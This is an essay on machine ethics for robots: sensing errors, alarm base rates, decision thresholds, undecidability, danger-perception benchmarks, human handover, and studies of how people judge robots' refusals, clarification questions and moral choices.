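Several steps lie between the sensors and a predicate such as "humanAssents", and a different kind of error can enter at each.

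| Step | With the fallen woman | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the facts | Designers decide in advance to represent her position, her responsiveness and her assent | They leave out something that matters, such as who else is in the room |
| Detection | The robot finds a human shape in the image | A sofa hides her, or a coat on the floor looks like her |
| Classification | It labels the shape "on the floor" | She is doing her stretching exercises |
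| Inference | It takes "leave it" as a refusal of an ambulance | She was talking to the dog |
| Prediction | It estimates what will happen if it waits | She looks well but is bleeding internally |

Errors of detection and classification are fairly easy to measure, because people can check a recording to see whether somebody was on the floor. Errors of inference are harder to measure, because no recording shows what the woman meant. Engineers have to train and test that step on other people's guesses. Errors of prediction are discovered late, if at all. For example, once the robot has called an ambulance, nobody finds out what would have happened if it had waited.

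The designers' choice of sensors affects every step. If they leave out the camera to protect the woman's privacy and fit a microphone and a pressure mat instead, the robot can detect a thud but not blood, so it cannot apply a rule about bleeding, however carefully an ethicist has worded it. A heat camera can find a body in the dark without recording a face, but someone napping on the rug looks much the same in its images as someone who has fainted.

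Errors also accumulate. Suppose the robot is 95 per cent likely to get the woman's words right, 90 per cent likely to be right that she was answering its offer, and 90 per cent likely to be right that she had understood the offer. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps were right, the chance that all three are right is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 77 per cent, so nearly one time in four the robot's conclusion rests on at least one mistake. If the software passes on only the most likely label at each step, the rule receives "not humanAssents" with no indication of this uncertainty.

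The description also goes out of date while the robot is deciding. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), an overview by a group called Grid Robotics, recommends measuring this as the observation age:

observation age = time the action takes effect − time the sensors captured the scene

The most capable AI models take seconds to tens of seconds to make a decision. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers seven metres in five seconds, so a robot acting on a five-second-old image may steer around a person's old position when that person is now in its path. Many simulated tests hide this problem by pausing the simulation while the model computes its decision. In one test of eight vision-language models on difficult routes, there were 12.3 times as many collisions when the simulation kept running. The models finished about as many tasks as they did with the pauses, but the share they finished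 safely fell from 19.8 to 0.7 per cent.

A refusal can also become outdated. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes software that keeps a record of what happened, such as a robot picking up a cup, separate from what is true now, such as whether the cup is still in its gripper. A care robot needs to distinguish "she refused" from "she still refuses" in the same way. The overview cites one study in which robots' memory failed mainly at replacing outdated facts, and less at retaining old ones. A robot with that weakness would keep respecting a refusal the woman had since withdrawn.

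### A fall alarm that is usually false

Even a good detector can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose, to take invented but plausible numbers, that a robot finds a real fall in 1 of every 1,000 checks. Its detector catches 95 per cent of falls and gives a false alarm in 2 per cent of the other checks. In 100,000 checks, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
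| Fall | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No fall | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Therefore, 95 of the 2,093 alarms, or about 4.5 per cent, are for real falls. False alarms outnumber real ones because falls are so rare that 2 per cent of the ordinary checks is far more than 95 per cent of the falls.

Whether the robot should call for help at 4.5 per cent depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *p* be the probability of a fall, and let a missed fall be *k* times as bad as a needless call. Calling is better when the expected harm of staying silent is greater than the expected harm of calling:

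*p* × *k* > 1 − *p*, which is the same as *p* > 1 / (1 + *k*)

If a missed fall is 100 times as bad as a needless call, the threshold for calling is 1/101, or about 1 per cent, and the robot should call even though the alarm is probably false. If a missed fall is only 20 times as bad, the threshold is 4.8 per cent and the robot should not call. The decision changes at a ratio of about 21.

No sensor can measure *k*, which compares the harm of leaving a woman on a cold floor for hours with the harm of sending an ambulance crew to someone who is watching television. A missed fall harms the woman, while a needless call also takes up the crew's time and may delay help for another patient. An engineer who treats the threshold as a technical setting is still choosing a value for *k*. Software that reports whichever label is more likely has a threshold of 50 per cent. That threshold is right only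 if *k* is 1, which means that leaving an injured woman on the floor is no worse than a wasted journey, a view few people would defend if they saw it written down.

Deontologists who refuse to compare harms must still choose how probable a fall has to be before the robot acts. A duty to help people who have fallen requires the robot to act when somebody has fallen, but the robot can only estimate the probability that somebody has. The same applies to a duty to respect refusals.

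The ratio may also change as the robot works. If it checks once an hour, there will be a fall about every six weeks and a false alarm about every two days. After a month of visits, the emergency service might lower the priority of calls from that address, or the woman might switch the robot off. Either risk would make the next needless call more harmful than the first.

A second sensor helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it has the same error rates and the robot calls only when both sensors raise an alarm, the robot makes 40 needless calls instead of 1,998, and about 69 per cent of its calls are for real falls. But it responds to only 90 of the 100 falls, instead of 95. This is clearly the better arrangement for someone who considers a missed fall 100 times as bad as a needless call. Someone who considers it more than about 412 times as bad should still want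 the robot to call on the first sensor's alarm alone. The second sensor adds very little if the same things set off both, such as a large dog on the rug.

### The fact that nobody represented

These calculations concern a fact the designers had thought of. The robot can assign a probability to a fall because its software represents falls, but it cannot do the same for a gas leak if nothing in the software represents gas.

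In *Position*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) say that before a system can apply any moral norm, it has to work out which aspects of the situation are morally relevant, and that there is no general method for doing so. They call this the feature problem. Their paper is about evaluating the moral reasoning of language models, which receive their situations in words. A robot's task is harder because it also has to find the relevant feature in its sensor data.

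Researchers have mostly handled the problem one task at a time. Kierans and colleagues cite work in which a model extracted the important information from many variations of a scenario. The method worked in controlled settings but doesn't generalise to new situations. Researchers can't copy the human method either, because nobody has a unified computational account of how people pick out what is important. Test designers can only score the features they anticipated, so a robot can get full marks and still miss something important that the designers also missed.

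Kierans and colleagues count a moral theory as correctly applied when a judgement follows validly from the theory's principles and the morally relevant features of the case. By that standard, a robot can reason validly and still fail because it started from the wrong features. They expect better formal versions of moral theories to help, since many theories specify which features are relevant. This seems right for narrow duties, such as the duty not to deceive, where the relevant feature is what the listener will believe. Utilitarianism gives much less guidance, because almost anything in a room can affect somebody's welfare.

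Better sensors and more data reduce uncertainty about a fact the robot already represents, but they don't help with a fact it doesn't represent. A confidence score doesn't help either. The robot may be 99 per cent sure that the woman said no, and be correct, but not represent the fact that her son is standing behind it, shaking his head at her.

A vision-language model may mention the son although no engineer listed relatives, but it also has to recognise when the picture does not contain the answer. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports a test of this, AbstainEQA, in which the best of the leading models recognised 42.79 per cent of the questions that could not be answered from what they had observed, compared with 91.17 per cent for people. A robot relying on such a model may well give an answer when asked whether the stove is off, even if the stove is out of view.

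### Refusals and combatants

A refusal of help shows the difference between an uncertain fact and a missing one. If the robot is unsure whether the woman said "no" or "now", a better microphone or a repeated question can reduce the uncertainty. But if she refuses because she wrongly believes she would have to pay for the ambulance, a robot that represents only assent will ask again, hear the same clear "no", and become more confident that it should do nothing. The ALMI rule's designers thought of unconscious people, so the rule distinguishes them from people who refuse. Designers may discover other missing facts only after an accident.

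Telling civilians from combatants is harder. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes why some people find robot soldiers attractive. They would be free of rage, revenge and bias, and engineers could program the laws of war into them. But the robot would still have to work out who everyone is. Under those laws, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A person's status depends largely on their actions and intentions, which are hard to judge from camera footage. Anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

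Suppose that 1 in 50 people in a town is a combatant, and that a detector has the same error rates as the fall detector. Among 10,000 people, it flags 190 of the 200 combatants and 196 of the 9,800 civilians, so slightly more than half of the people it flags are civilians. If killing a civilian is 100 times as bad as sparing a combatant, firing is justified only when the probability that the target is a combatant is above 100/101, or about 99 per cent. With the same ratio, calling for help for the woman who fell was justified at about 1 per cent, because doing nothing was the worse mistake in that case. To reach 99 per cent in this town, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one civilian in 5,200. Many people would reject any such ratio and hold that a machine should never fire on the basis of a probability. The legal presumption in favour of civilians gives some support to their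 view, though it doesn't specify a threshold.

Leaving out a relevant feature is at least as dangerous. A detector may identify rifles perfectly and still flag as a combatant a farmer who carries one to guard his goats. If its designers gave it no category for surrender, it will classify a soldier with his hands up as an armed soldier, with high confidence, and this will be correct within the categories it has. Combatants, unlike the care robot's user, also have a reason to fool the system by looking like civilians, so error rates measured on a test range may not hold in the field.

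### Choices that no program can always get right

Some ignorance would remain even with perfect sensors. Englert and colleagues argue for this with four versions of the trolley problem, each set near a railway switch:

1. A trolley is heading for some children, and you can divert it only towards workmen. Neither choice is simply right.
2. A notorious villainess stands at the switch, ready to send the trolley towards the workmen, and you can stop her only by shooting her. Unknown to you, she is about to repent.
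3. She is already pulling the lever, but rust has jammed the switch, so shooting her would again do needless harm. You don't know about the rust.
4. She has built a computer control for the repaired switch and hands over its complete source code. A robot guard must release her if the software would never send a trolley onto a closed track where people are working, and must hold her if it ever would.

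In the fourth version, the code contains everything needed to determine the right answer, and nothing is random. Englert and colleagues show that no algorithm can find the answer in every such case.

Their proof rests on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. If a program *A* could always answer this question, a programmer could use it to write another program, *A*′. Given any program, *A*′ uses *A* to determine whether that program would stop if it ran on its own code. *A*′ then loops forever if the program would stop, and stops if it wouldn't. When run on its own code, *A*′ would therefore stop if and only if it looped forever. This is a contradiction, so *A* cannot exist.

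For any program *B*, the villainess can write switch software that reads a signal of length *n*, runs *B* for *n* steps, and sends the trolley at the workmen only if *B* has stopped by then. This software is deadly for a long enough signal if *B* eventually stops, and harmless otherwise. A guard that could judge all such software correctly could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. In the strictest version of the case, the villainess promises that her program is fast. That doesn't help the guard, because the switch software always finishes quickly.

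The mathematics is sound, but the result is narrower than a "logical limitation to machine ethics" might suggest. It rules out a method that is right about every possible program, but a guard may still judge most actual programs correctly, as Englert and colleagues accept. The guard could also refuse to install any software without a proof of safety, since a computer can check a finished proof. An honest engineer who failed to find a proof would then stay in custody, which counts as a moral failure in their story, but the workmen would be safe.

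A real switch controller also has limited memory, so it can be in only a limited number of states. In principle a checker could go through them all, so undecidability doesn't stop a real guard, but there may be far too many states to check in the time available. Just 300 bits of memory allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The undecidable question in the example is also a question about software, and the ethical choice is easy once that question is answered. An engineer with no interest in morality would be equally unable to answer it. Englert and colleagues deliberately make no claim about whether a human guard would do better, so their argument gives no reason to prefer a human guard.

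Undecidability matters most where a robot has to vouch for other software, or where people have to vouch for the robot. Englert and colleagues suggest that their result supports the suspicion that the moral behaviour of AI systems may be hard to predict or verify. Undecidability doesn't matter in the case of the woman on the floor, because the robot next to her lacks relevant information, like the person who does not know about the rust.

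### Testing models on physical danger

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests how much the leading models of September 2025 could pick up about a robot's situation. It uses ASIMOV-2.0, the successor to the benchmark that Google DeepMind used for robot constitutions. One AI model wrote scenarios based on American hospital injury reports and on the physical limits of robots, and another could criticise the drafts. People then supplied the correct answers. The researchers dropped items on which the raters disagreed too much, which makes the answers more reliable but also removes the ambiguous situations in which a robot most needs good judgement.

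The injury test has 319 short written scenarios. In one, a three-year-old has put a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the robot could point to him and tell her. The model has to identify the most likely injury, estimate its severity, determine whether the proposed action would change the danger, and estimate the severity again after the action.

| Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
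| Which injury is likeliest? | 92.3% on average for three leading models |
| Is the risk highly severe? | 88.7% on average for the same models |
| What effect would the action have? | 74% for the top models |
| How severe is the risk after the action? | 66% for the top models |

The models were noticeably worse at judging actions than scenes, and a consequentialist robot depends on judgements about actions. Smaller models generally did even worse, but they are the ones that run fast enough on a robot for continuous monitoring.

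For the video test, Jindal and colleagues generated 287 clips of five to ten seconds. In 94 of them somebody is realistically injured, and the other 193 show no realistic injury but may look as though they do. The models found risks harder to recognise in video than in text, with a gap of 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1, 40 per cent for GPT-5 and much less for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also had to name the last moment at which someone could still have prevented the injury. In an example that Google DeepMind has published, a model watching a child near an electrical outlet puts that moment at 3.5 seconds. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average and came within half a second in 56 per cent of the clips. This average treats early and late answers alike, but only a robot that acts early can still prevent the injury. Jindal and colleagues therefore compared the direction of the errors and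 found that Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to intervene earlier than GPT-5.

The models did worst when they had to take a robot's own body into account. Each of 164 images came with a limit, such as a gripper that cannot hold objects with an off-centre weight, and the model had to point to something the robot could safely handle. Every model violated the limits at least 30 per cent of the time, and the detailed results range from 38.6 to 75 per cent. The models struggled most with limits involving the gripper's shape and type. The measure counts a violation whenever a model points inside an unsuitable object, so a model that pointed at nothing would get a perfect score. Jindal and colleagues therefore checked that their own improved model still pointed accurately. They had trained it on only 200 examples to list every object and test each against the limit, and it violated the limits less often than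 any of the major models.

Newer models are considerably more capable. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's July 2026 reasoning model, which watches live video, follows safety instructions and detects nearby people better than other leading models. The model halted a humanoid robot because someone was close, and resumed work only once the area was clear.

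Two other measurements concern how well the model follows what is happening. When it had to say which fifth of a task the robot had reached, it was right 57.4 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. It found the frame in which a key event happened, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 per cent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. The model did better than earlier models on progress and was competitive with much larger ones on timing, but a robot that pours coffee for a second too long may scald someone. Parada notes that the model can carry out tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. Even if it made only one mistake per thousand decisions, about a quarter of 300-decision tasks would contain at least one mistake.

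ASIMOV-Agentic, the benchmark published with the model, tests refusals and requests for help. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals* page, it also tests whether a model stops the robot when hardware fails or a person is too close, and whether it holds back tasks that are beyond the abilities of the robot's action model or too unlike that model's training. The benchmark usefully rewards holding back such tasks and asking for help, since both require a model to recognise the limits of what it knows or can do. Both still depend on the model detecting that something is unclear.

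Google DeepMind does not treat its Gemini Robotics ER 2 model as reliable enough for a care robot's most serious duties. The *Gemini Robotics ER 2* model card (2026), the official description of the model and its limits, forbids using it for safety-critical work and gives healthcare as an example. That ban would presumably cover deciding whether an injured woman needs an ambulance.

### Asking, stopping and handing over

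When a robot is unsure, the easiest remedy is often to look again. In an example from *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, a robot's grasping software reports that it has picked up a cup, but the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. The robot infers that the cup's handle had hidden the grasping point, moves to another side and tries again. A care robot could likewise drive round the sofa for a better view before it calls anyone.

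Asking the woman gives the robot her own account of what she wants, which no camera can provide. It works best on uncertainty the robot already represents, such as whether she said "no" or "now". An open question can also bring up considerations the robot doesn't already represent. If the robot asks "Why don't you want me to call?", she may mention the cost, and a robot run by a language model could tell her that the ambulance is free, if it is. Software with a fixed list of predicates would have no way to represent her answer. Asking also takes time, and silence is ambiguous, since she may be unconscious, offended or out of the microphone's range.

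When a robot is in doubt, stopping is usually the safest response if it is armed, but a care robot that stops may leave someone on the floor. Stopping can itself be dangerous if the robot is carrying boiling water or supporting the woman's weight. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* therefore requires the software, after cancelling an action, to confirm that the movement has ended and that the robot is in a suitable holding position before sending a conflicting command. It also recommends a fast, separate monitor that can slow or stop the robot without waiting for the main model. A monitor that always stopped the robot near people would keep it from helping the fallen woman, because it has to approach her.

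The remaining option is to hand the decision to a person. Bonnemains and colleagues suggest that a machine sharing authority with an operator could present the possible decisions with arguments for and against each, drawn from moral theories the operator might not have considered. That would work when there are a few minutes to decide. ALMI's original rule allows four minutes after a fall, so an operator who took 30 seconds to answer and a minute to understand the scene would have two and a half minutes left. If a robot's arm is swinging towards a child, the operator has no time to read arguments, so the robot has to make itself safe first.

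People are also poor at taking over suddenly from a machine that usually works. Their attention drifts while it runs well, and when they have to take over, they must work out what it was doing and why it stopped. Under stress, they may fix on one display and miss the others. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to take over. The aircraft could still fly, but they did not work out what was happening to it, and it hit the sea less than five minutes later.

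A remote operator for care robots would instead be interrupted too often. If each robot checked once an hour with the fall detector described above, an operator responsible for 100 homes would receive about 50 alarms a day, two of them real. The operator would learn to expect false alarms and would probably dismiss a real one eventually. The operator also sees the room through the robot's camera, so a sofa that hides the woman from the robot hides her from the operator too.

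An AI model could filter the alarms first, but *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a study in which a language model acting as a safety judge failed on nearly 83 per cent of unsafe sequences of robot actions, either passing them as safe or misidentifying the unsafe step. A handover is more likely to work if the robot starts it early, holds a safe position until the person is ready, and passes on the raw images as well as its conclusions. Nobody yet knows how well robots do this because, according to the same overview, researchers still have no workable way to test cancelling a robot's action or taking over from it.

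## How people respond when a robot refuses, asks or chooses

Asking a question is often the best thing an unsure robot can do, but people draw conclusions from its questions, as they do from its movements and refusals. Researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI), who study largely by experiment how people and robots deal with each other, treat a robot's act partly as a message about which norms the robot accepts. A robot can therefore reach the right verdict and still do harm by expressing it badly.

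In *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues, 2016), someone asks a kitchen robot for something to cut a tomato with. A knife is the right thing to bring, but a robot that comes up silently behind a person with a blade looks like an attacker. The robot therefore compares its planned action with situations stored in memory. The closest match, with a similarity score of 0.4465, is someone creeping up on a person and hitting them with a baseball bat. Because that is unacceptable, the robot adds a spoken warning to its plan. The closest match is then a person who warns others while carrying a hot saucepan behind them, and the robot goes ahead.

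The second-closest match to the robot's original plan, with a score of 0.4285, was someone surprising a friend with flowers, which is acceptable. If that match had scored slightly higher, the robot would have approved its original plan and approached in silence.

### Asking which forbidden thing someone means

Jackson and Williams (2020) describe a similar problem with questions in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*. Suppose someone tells a robot to punch "the student" when two students, Alice and Bob, are in the room. A typical robot asks which one the speaker means. If the answer is Alice, it refuses because punching is forbidden. But its question implied that it was willing to punch one of them, and its refusal to punch Alice does not rule out punching Bob.

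Jackson and Williams explain the implication using the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation. People assume that a cooperative speaker asks only for information that is relevant and needed, and which student is meant matters only to someone prepared to punch at least one of them. The problem arises because the software component that works out what the words refer to triggers the question as soon as it finds two candidates, before the moral check has run.

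Their solution is to check every reading of the command before asking anything:

1. List the possible readings.
2. Simulate each one in a copy of the robot's model of the world, to see whether it requires anything forbidden or impossible.
3. Set aside the readings that fail, and record why.
4. If several readings remain, ask which one the person meant, and mention only those. If one remains, announce that assumption and start the task. If none remains, explain what is wrong with each.

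They demonstrated this with a simulated robot and objects that included two notebooks and two vases. When told to get "the notebook", the robot asks which one. When told to destroy "the notebook", it refuses to destroy either one. When told to get "the vase", it says it assumes the speaker means the plastic one, because its rules forbid fetching the fragile one.

The assumption about the vase saves time, but it may be wrong, for instance if there is a third vase that the robot cannot see. Jackson and Williams accept that a robot should ask for confirmation when a mistake would be serious. This applies to a care robot asked for "my tablets", because a rule against touching one of two bottles would not be evidence that the user wanted the other. The method also works poorly on very vague commands. "Take the thing to the place" may have hundreds of possible meanings, too many to simulate quickly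 or to list in a question.

To test the method, Jackson and Williams showed each of 80 American adults one of two videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot. In both, an office worker who is alone with the robot claims to deserve a bonus and tells it to steal the cash box. In one video, the robot asks whether to steal the green box or the red one. In the other, it says it cannot steal either box because stealing is forbidden. They report the results as Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if the predicted difference exists than if it does not.

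| What viewers rated | Effect of checking first | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's intelligence | Higher | 798 |
| How appropriate its reply was | Higher | 7,691 |
| Whether the robot would consider the theft permissible | Lower | 12,924 |
| Whether the viewers themselves considered it permissible for the robot to comply | Lower | 18.7 |

The largest figure is the least surprising, since the robot in the second video states that stealing is forbidden. The smallest figure is still strong evidence, and it is the most important because it concerns the viewers' own morals. But no group watched a video that stopped before the robot's reply, so the experiment cannot show whether the refusal strengthened the viewers' objection to theft or the question weakened it. Earlier experiments by the same researchers support the second explanation, because people considered a forbidden act more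 permissible after seeing a robot ask for clarification about it.

### Refusing a command

A robot may have several reasons to refuse, and the one it gives affects what people conclude. In 2015, the roboticists Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz proposed five conditions for a robot to check before it obeys:

- **Knowledge:** it knows how to do the task.
- **Capacity:** it is physically able to do it.
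- **Timing:** it can do it now, given its other goals.
- **Role:** its social role obliges it to do what this speaker asks.
- **Permissibility:** doing it would not violate a norm.

A robot can have more than one reason to refuse a command. If a stranger tells it to hit somebody and it gives only the first reason it finds, it may say that it doesn't know how to hit people, which suggests that it would if it learned how. Jackson and Williams' algorithm could give the same impression, because it keeps impossible and forbidden interpretations of a command in one list and introduces both kinds of reason with "I cannot". A robot can avoid this by giving the moral reason whenever there is one, even if a practical reason would be enough to refuse.

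A refusal also implies criticism of the person who gave the command. Jackson and Williams cite early work in which people liked a robot less if the politeness of its refusal did not match the seriousness of the offence. For example, a blunt reply that may suit a thief would insult an old man who wanted a second biscuit against his doctor's advice. Their system announces every prohibition in the same flat wording, and they leave open whether the wording should vary.

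Designers must also choose whether to base a robot's refusal on a rule ("stealing is wrong") or on a social role ("a good assistant would not steal from the office"). Role ethics, which has roots in Confucian thought, derives people's duties from their relationships. A robot that follows it can respond to the same request differently depending on its role. A robot waiter should probably bring a customer a second dessert, while a robot babysitter might refuse to give a child one. Jackson and Williams are developing robots that follow different norms in different roles.

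There is little evidence on which moral appeals by robots persuade people best. In 2021, Williams and other researchers gave people a chance to earn extra money by cheating. Beforehand, a robot urged them to be honest by appealing to a rule, to good character or to their role. The advice did not reduce cheating overall, though there were preliminary signs that the appeal to a rule worked best. People may react differently to a robot that refuses to do what they want than to one that only gives advice.

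### Blaming a robot for its choice

When a robot makes a moral choice, people may judge it by different standards from those they apply to a human. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, tested this in two online experiments with a total of 316 participants. They used a trolley-type dilemma, a doubtful benchmark for robots, to measure people's reactions. In it, either a repairman or a "state-of-the-art repair robot" sees a runaway train carrying four miners towards a wall. Diverting the train would save them but kill a miner on a side track. Participants judged whether diverting it was permissible, then learned what the agent had decided and rated how much blame it deserved.

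Malle and colleagues found that people expected robots, more than humans, to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and blamed robots more than humans when they did not. Later research has not supported the two findings equally.

The difference in expectations is doubtful, at least for Americans. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) reanalysed the first of the 2015 experiments. Of its 127 participants, 73.5 per cent of those who read about a robot considered the diversion permissible, as did 65.4 per cent of those who read about a human, a gap that chance could easily produce. Later American replications found no difference. In Japan, however, Komatsu and colleagues found a gap of about ten percentage points in each of two experiments. The second used a harsher case, in which the agent stops the train by opening a chute through which a miner falls to his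 death.

The difference in blame has held up better, though it is small. The table gives average blame, rated on a slider from none to the most possible.

| Experiment | Robot intervenes | Human intervenes | Robot holds back | Human holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2016, mechanical-looking robot | 24.0 | 47.9 | 31.4 | 27.8 |
| Japan, 2021, side track | 36.3 | 38.3 | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Japan and US, 2021, chute | 42.4 | 41.2 | 23.7 | 14.3 |

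In all three experiments, people blamed the robot more than the human for holding back. But in both 2021 experiments, they blamed the robot more for intervening than for holding back. A manufacturer who wanted to avoid blame would therefore program the robot to do nothing, although the usual summary, that people blame robots for inaction, seems to imply the opposite.

In the 2016 experiment, the asymmetry came mainly from leniency towards a robot that intervened, and in 2021 from severity towards one that held back. This may be partly because the 2016 averages include participants who rejected the idea of blaming a robot, many of whom set the slider to zero, while the 2021 averages exclude them. In the chute experiment, 25 per cent of the Americans and 19 per cent of the Japanese who read about a robot rejected it as a target of moral judgement or shifted the blame to its designers. Stuart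 and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, note that philosophers consider it absurd to blame robots, but that people do so anyway in some contexts.

### Appearance, wording and rank

*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) tested how a robot's appearance affects blame. Participants read the same story next to a drawing of a mechanical robot, a humanoid robot, a stationary AI or a man. They blamed the man, the humanoid robot and the AI more for intervening than for holding back. Only the mechanical robot received a different pattern of blame.

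The evidence for this asymmetry is inconsistent. The second of the three experiments, with 941 participants, did not reproduce it. In the first, the difference between the two robots was not statistically significant when they were compared directly. The asymmetry also disappeared when the story described the choice as directing the train "toward the single miner" instead of switching it onto the side rail.

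Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception* describes research at the University of Helsinki in which people considered a humanoid robot's moral decisions less ethically sound than the same decisions by a human or a traditional-looking robot. In the American experiments, by contrast, a human-like body led people to judge a robot as they would a human.

Other changes to the story also affect people's judgments. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, on rescues in which doing nothing was not an option. People judged a robot more favourably for saving one innocent victim than for saving two people who had caused the accident. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* reports that in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023), people judged an AI's intervention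 in the trolley case less permissible and more blameworthy than a human's, which is nearly the reverse of the 2015 result. In *Who's to Blame?* (2025), Meier, Wylie and Laham found that blame depended on whether an agent had violated a norm, not on whether it was a human or a machine.

Even the verbs used to describe an action can change how people assign responsibility for it. In *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, participants first read stories that described the characters' mental states, and rated humans as more responsible when the consequences were bad. When the researchers removed those descriptions and clarified the question about responsibility, participants gave both humans and robots more credit for good consequences than blame for bad ones.

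Social position may explain some of the differences. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz asked people about a drone strike that would kill a terrorist but endanger a child. Participants applied the same norms to human and artificial agents, yet blamed them differently. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* recounts that participants held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either. A pilot who cancels may be defying a chain of command, and people may not think of a drone as having a place in one. The finding in the later study's title also suggests that a robot's apparent rank affects blame.

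### Whether public judgements should set the rules

There is a reasonable case for basing a robot's rules on such findings. People have to live with these machines, and they will not trust a robot whose choices appal them. Philosophers have not settled the dilemmas, so a designer who ignores the public will probably apply personal opinions instead.

A designer who followed the 2015 experiments would make the robot more likely than a human to sacrifice one person for four, while one who followed the 2023 experiment would make it less likely. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, which compares attitudes in the US, Japan and Germany, describes the evidence on blaming machines as mixed and strongly dependent on context. If people forgive a mechanical-looking robot more readily for killing one miner to save four, a manufacturer could reduce the blame by changing the robot's casing,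 even though the robot would still kill the miner.

The experiments also give participants only a choice between two decisions by a robot, so they cannot object to the robot being in charge. Many people would prefer to object. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, by Bigman and Gray, reports nine studies in which people did not want machines to make moral decisions about driving, law, medicine or war, partly because machines lack a complete mind.

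Public judgements seem more useful for informing designers than for setting rules. They can show where a robot will need to explain itself or hand the decision to a person. For example, Wasielewska concludes from a review of studies, *Expectations towards the Morality of Robots*, that people find it less acceptable for a robot than for a human to take away someone's autonomy. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes a case where people accepted a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but objected when a machine made the same decision. They found it acceptable for both human and machine nurses to disobey an order that might violate a patient's autonomy.

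These results suggest that if somebody has to overrule the fallen woman who refuses an ambulance, people will accept it more readily from a nurse than from a robot. They do not prove that the robot should respect her refusal. The robot could call a nurse and let the nurse decide, provided there is time and the woman has not refused that call too.

### Two users and one robot

A robot in a public place may also have to disappoint one user to help another. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the robot settle such conflicts by simulating a negotiation between the users. In the paper's example, a robot is guiding Alice and a small child to a bathroom in a shopping mall when Bob, who is elderly, interrupts to ask the way to the pharmacy.

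The software needs each user's goal, the conditions that apply to them, and an ethical profile. In the profile, users rank from 1 to 5 how much priority they think various people should get, whoever those people are:

| Give priority to | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |
| Disabled people | 2 | 3 |
| People in urgent need | 3 | 3 |
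| People with health conditions | 5 | 3 |
| People with crowd anxiety | 3 | 1 |

The robot takes each side in turn and discloses one more condition in each offer. A side accepts if, by its own ranks, the other person's disclosed conditions outweigh all of its own. Bob's side starts, because he interrupted:

1. Bob's offer discloses that he is elderly. Alice's profile gives this 2 points, against 4 + 3 = 7 for her child and her urgency, so her side rejects it.
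2. Alice's counter-offer discloses the child. Bob's profile gives this 5 points, against 4 for his age, so his side accepts and the robot stays with Alice.

If neither side accepts, the robot falls back on a built-in rule such as first come, first served. Laws and emergencies override the whole procedure.

This method is attractive because people give way in the negotiation only by standards they chose themselves. Bob loses because he thinks small children should come before the elderly. But adding up the ranks can produce results that users would not endorse. Alice ranks health conditions highest, yet under her profile someone who is in a hurry and dislikes crowds scores 6 and goes ahead of someone with a health condition, who scores 5.

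The order of disclosure can also matter. Suppose Bob has the robot first and Alice interrupts. If the robot discloses her urgency first, Bob's profile scores it 3 against 4. As he has no further conditions, the published rule ends the negotiation, and Bob keeps the robot because he came first. If the robot discloses her child first, Alice gets it. Comparing all the conditions at once would avoid this and favour Alice under both profiles. Gradual disclosure protects privacy when two robots negotiate for different owners, but here a single robot already holds everyone's data. Reichert and colleagues also value gradual disclosure because it makes the decision easier to explain.

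The researchers tested the system on ten fictional users, who form 45 pairs. Each user in a pair took a turn interrupting, making 90 cases. All 90 outcomes matched those they had worked out by hand, and none depended on who interrupted. This shows that the software applies the profiles as intended, but not that real users would accept the results. Most decisions took between 1 and 1.6 seconds, even with 100 priorities in each profile. Setting up the interrupting user's data took about a second of that.

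Real users might also game the system by claiming a false condition or ranking every condition but their own at 1. The robot can verify some claims, for example by scanning the boarding pass of someone who says they are about to miss a flight. Reichert and colleagues leave fully strategic behaviour to future work.

The person who doesn't get priority will want a reason. Reichert and colleagues cite user studies in which people accepted an interruption more readily when they heard that it would benefit another user. Yet their robot must not reveal one user's conditions to another. It could tell Bob that somebody else has priority, but not that Alice has a child with her, even though that is the only fact that would justify his wait under his own ranking. Bob can probably see the child in this example, but if Alice's claim rested on a health condition, he would have to trust the robot's decision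 without knowing the reason.

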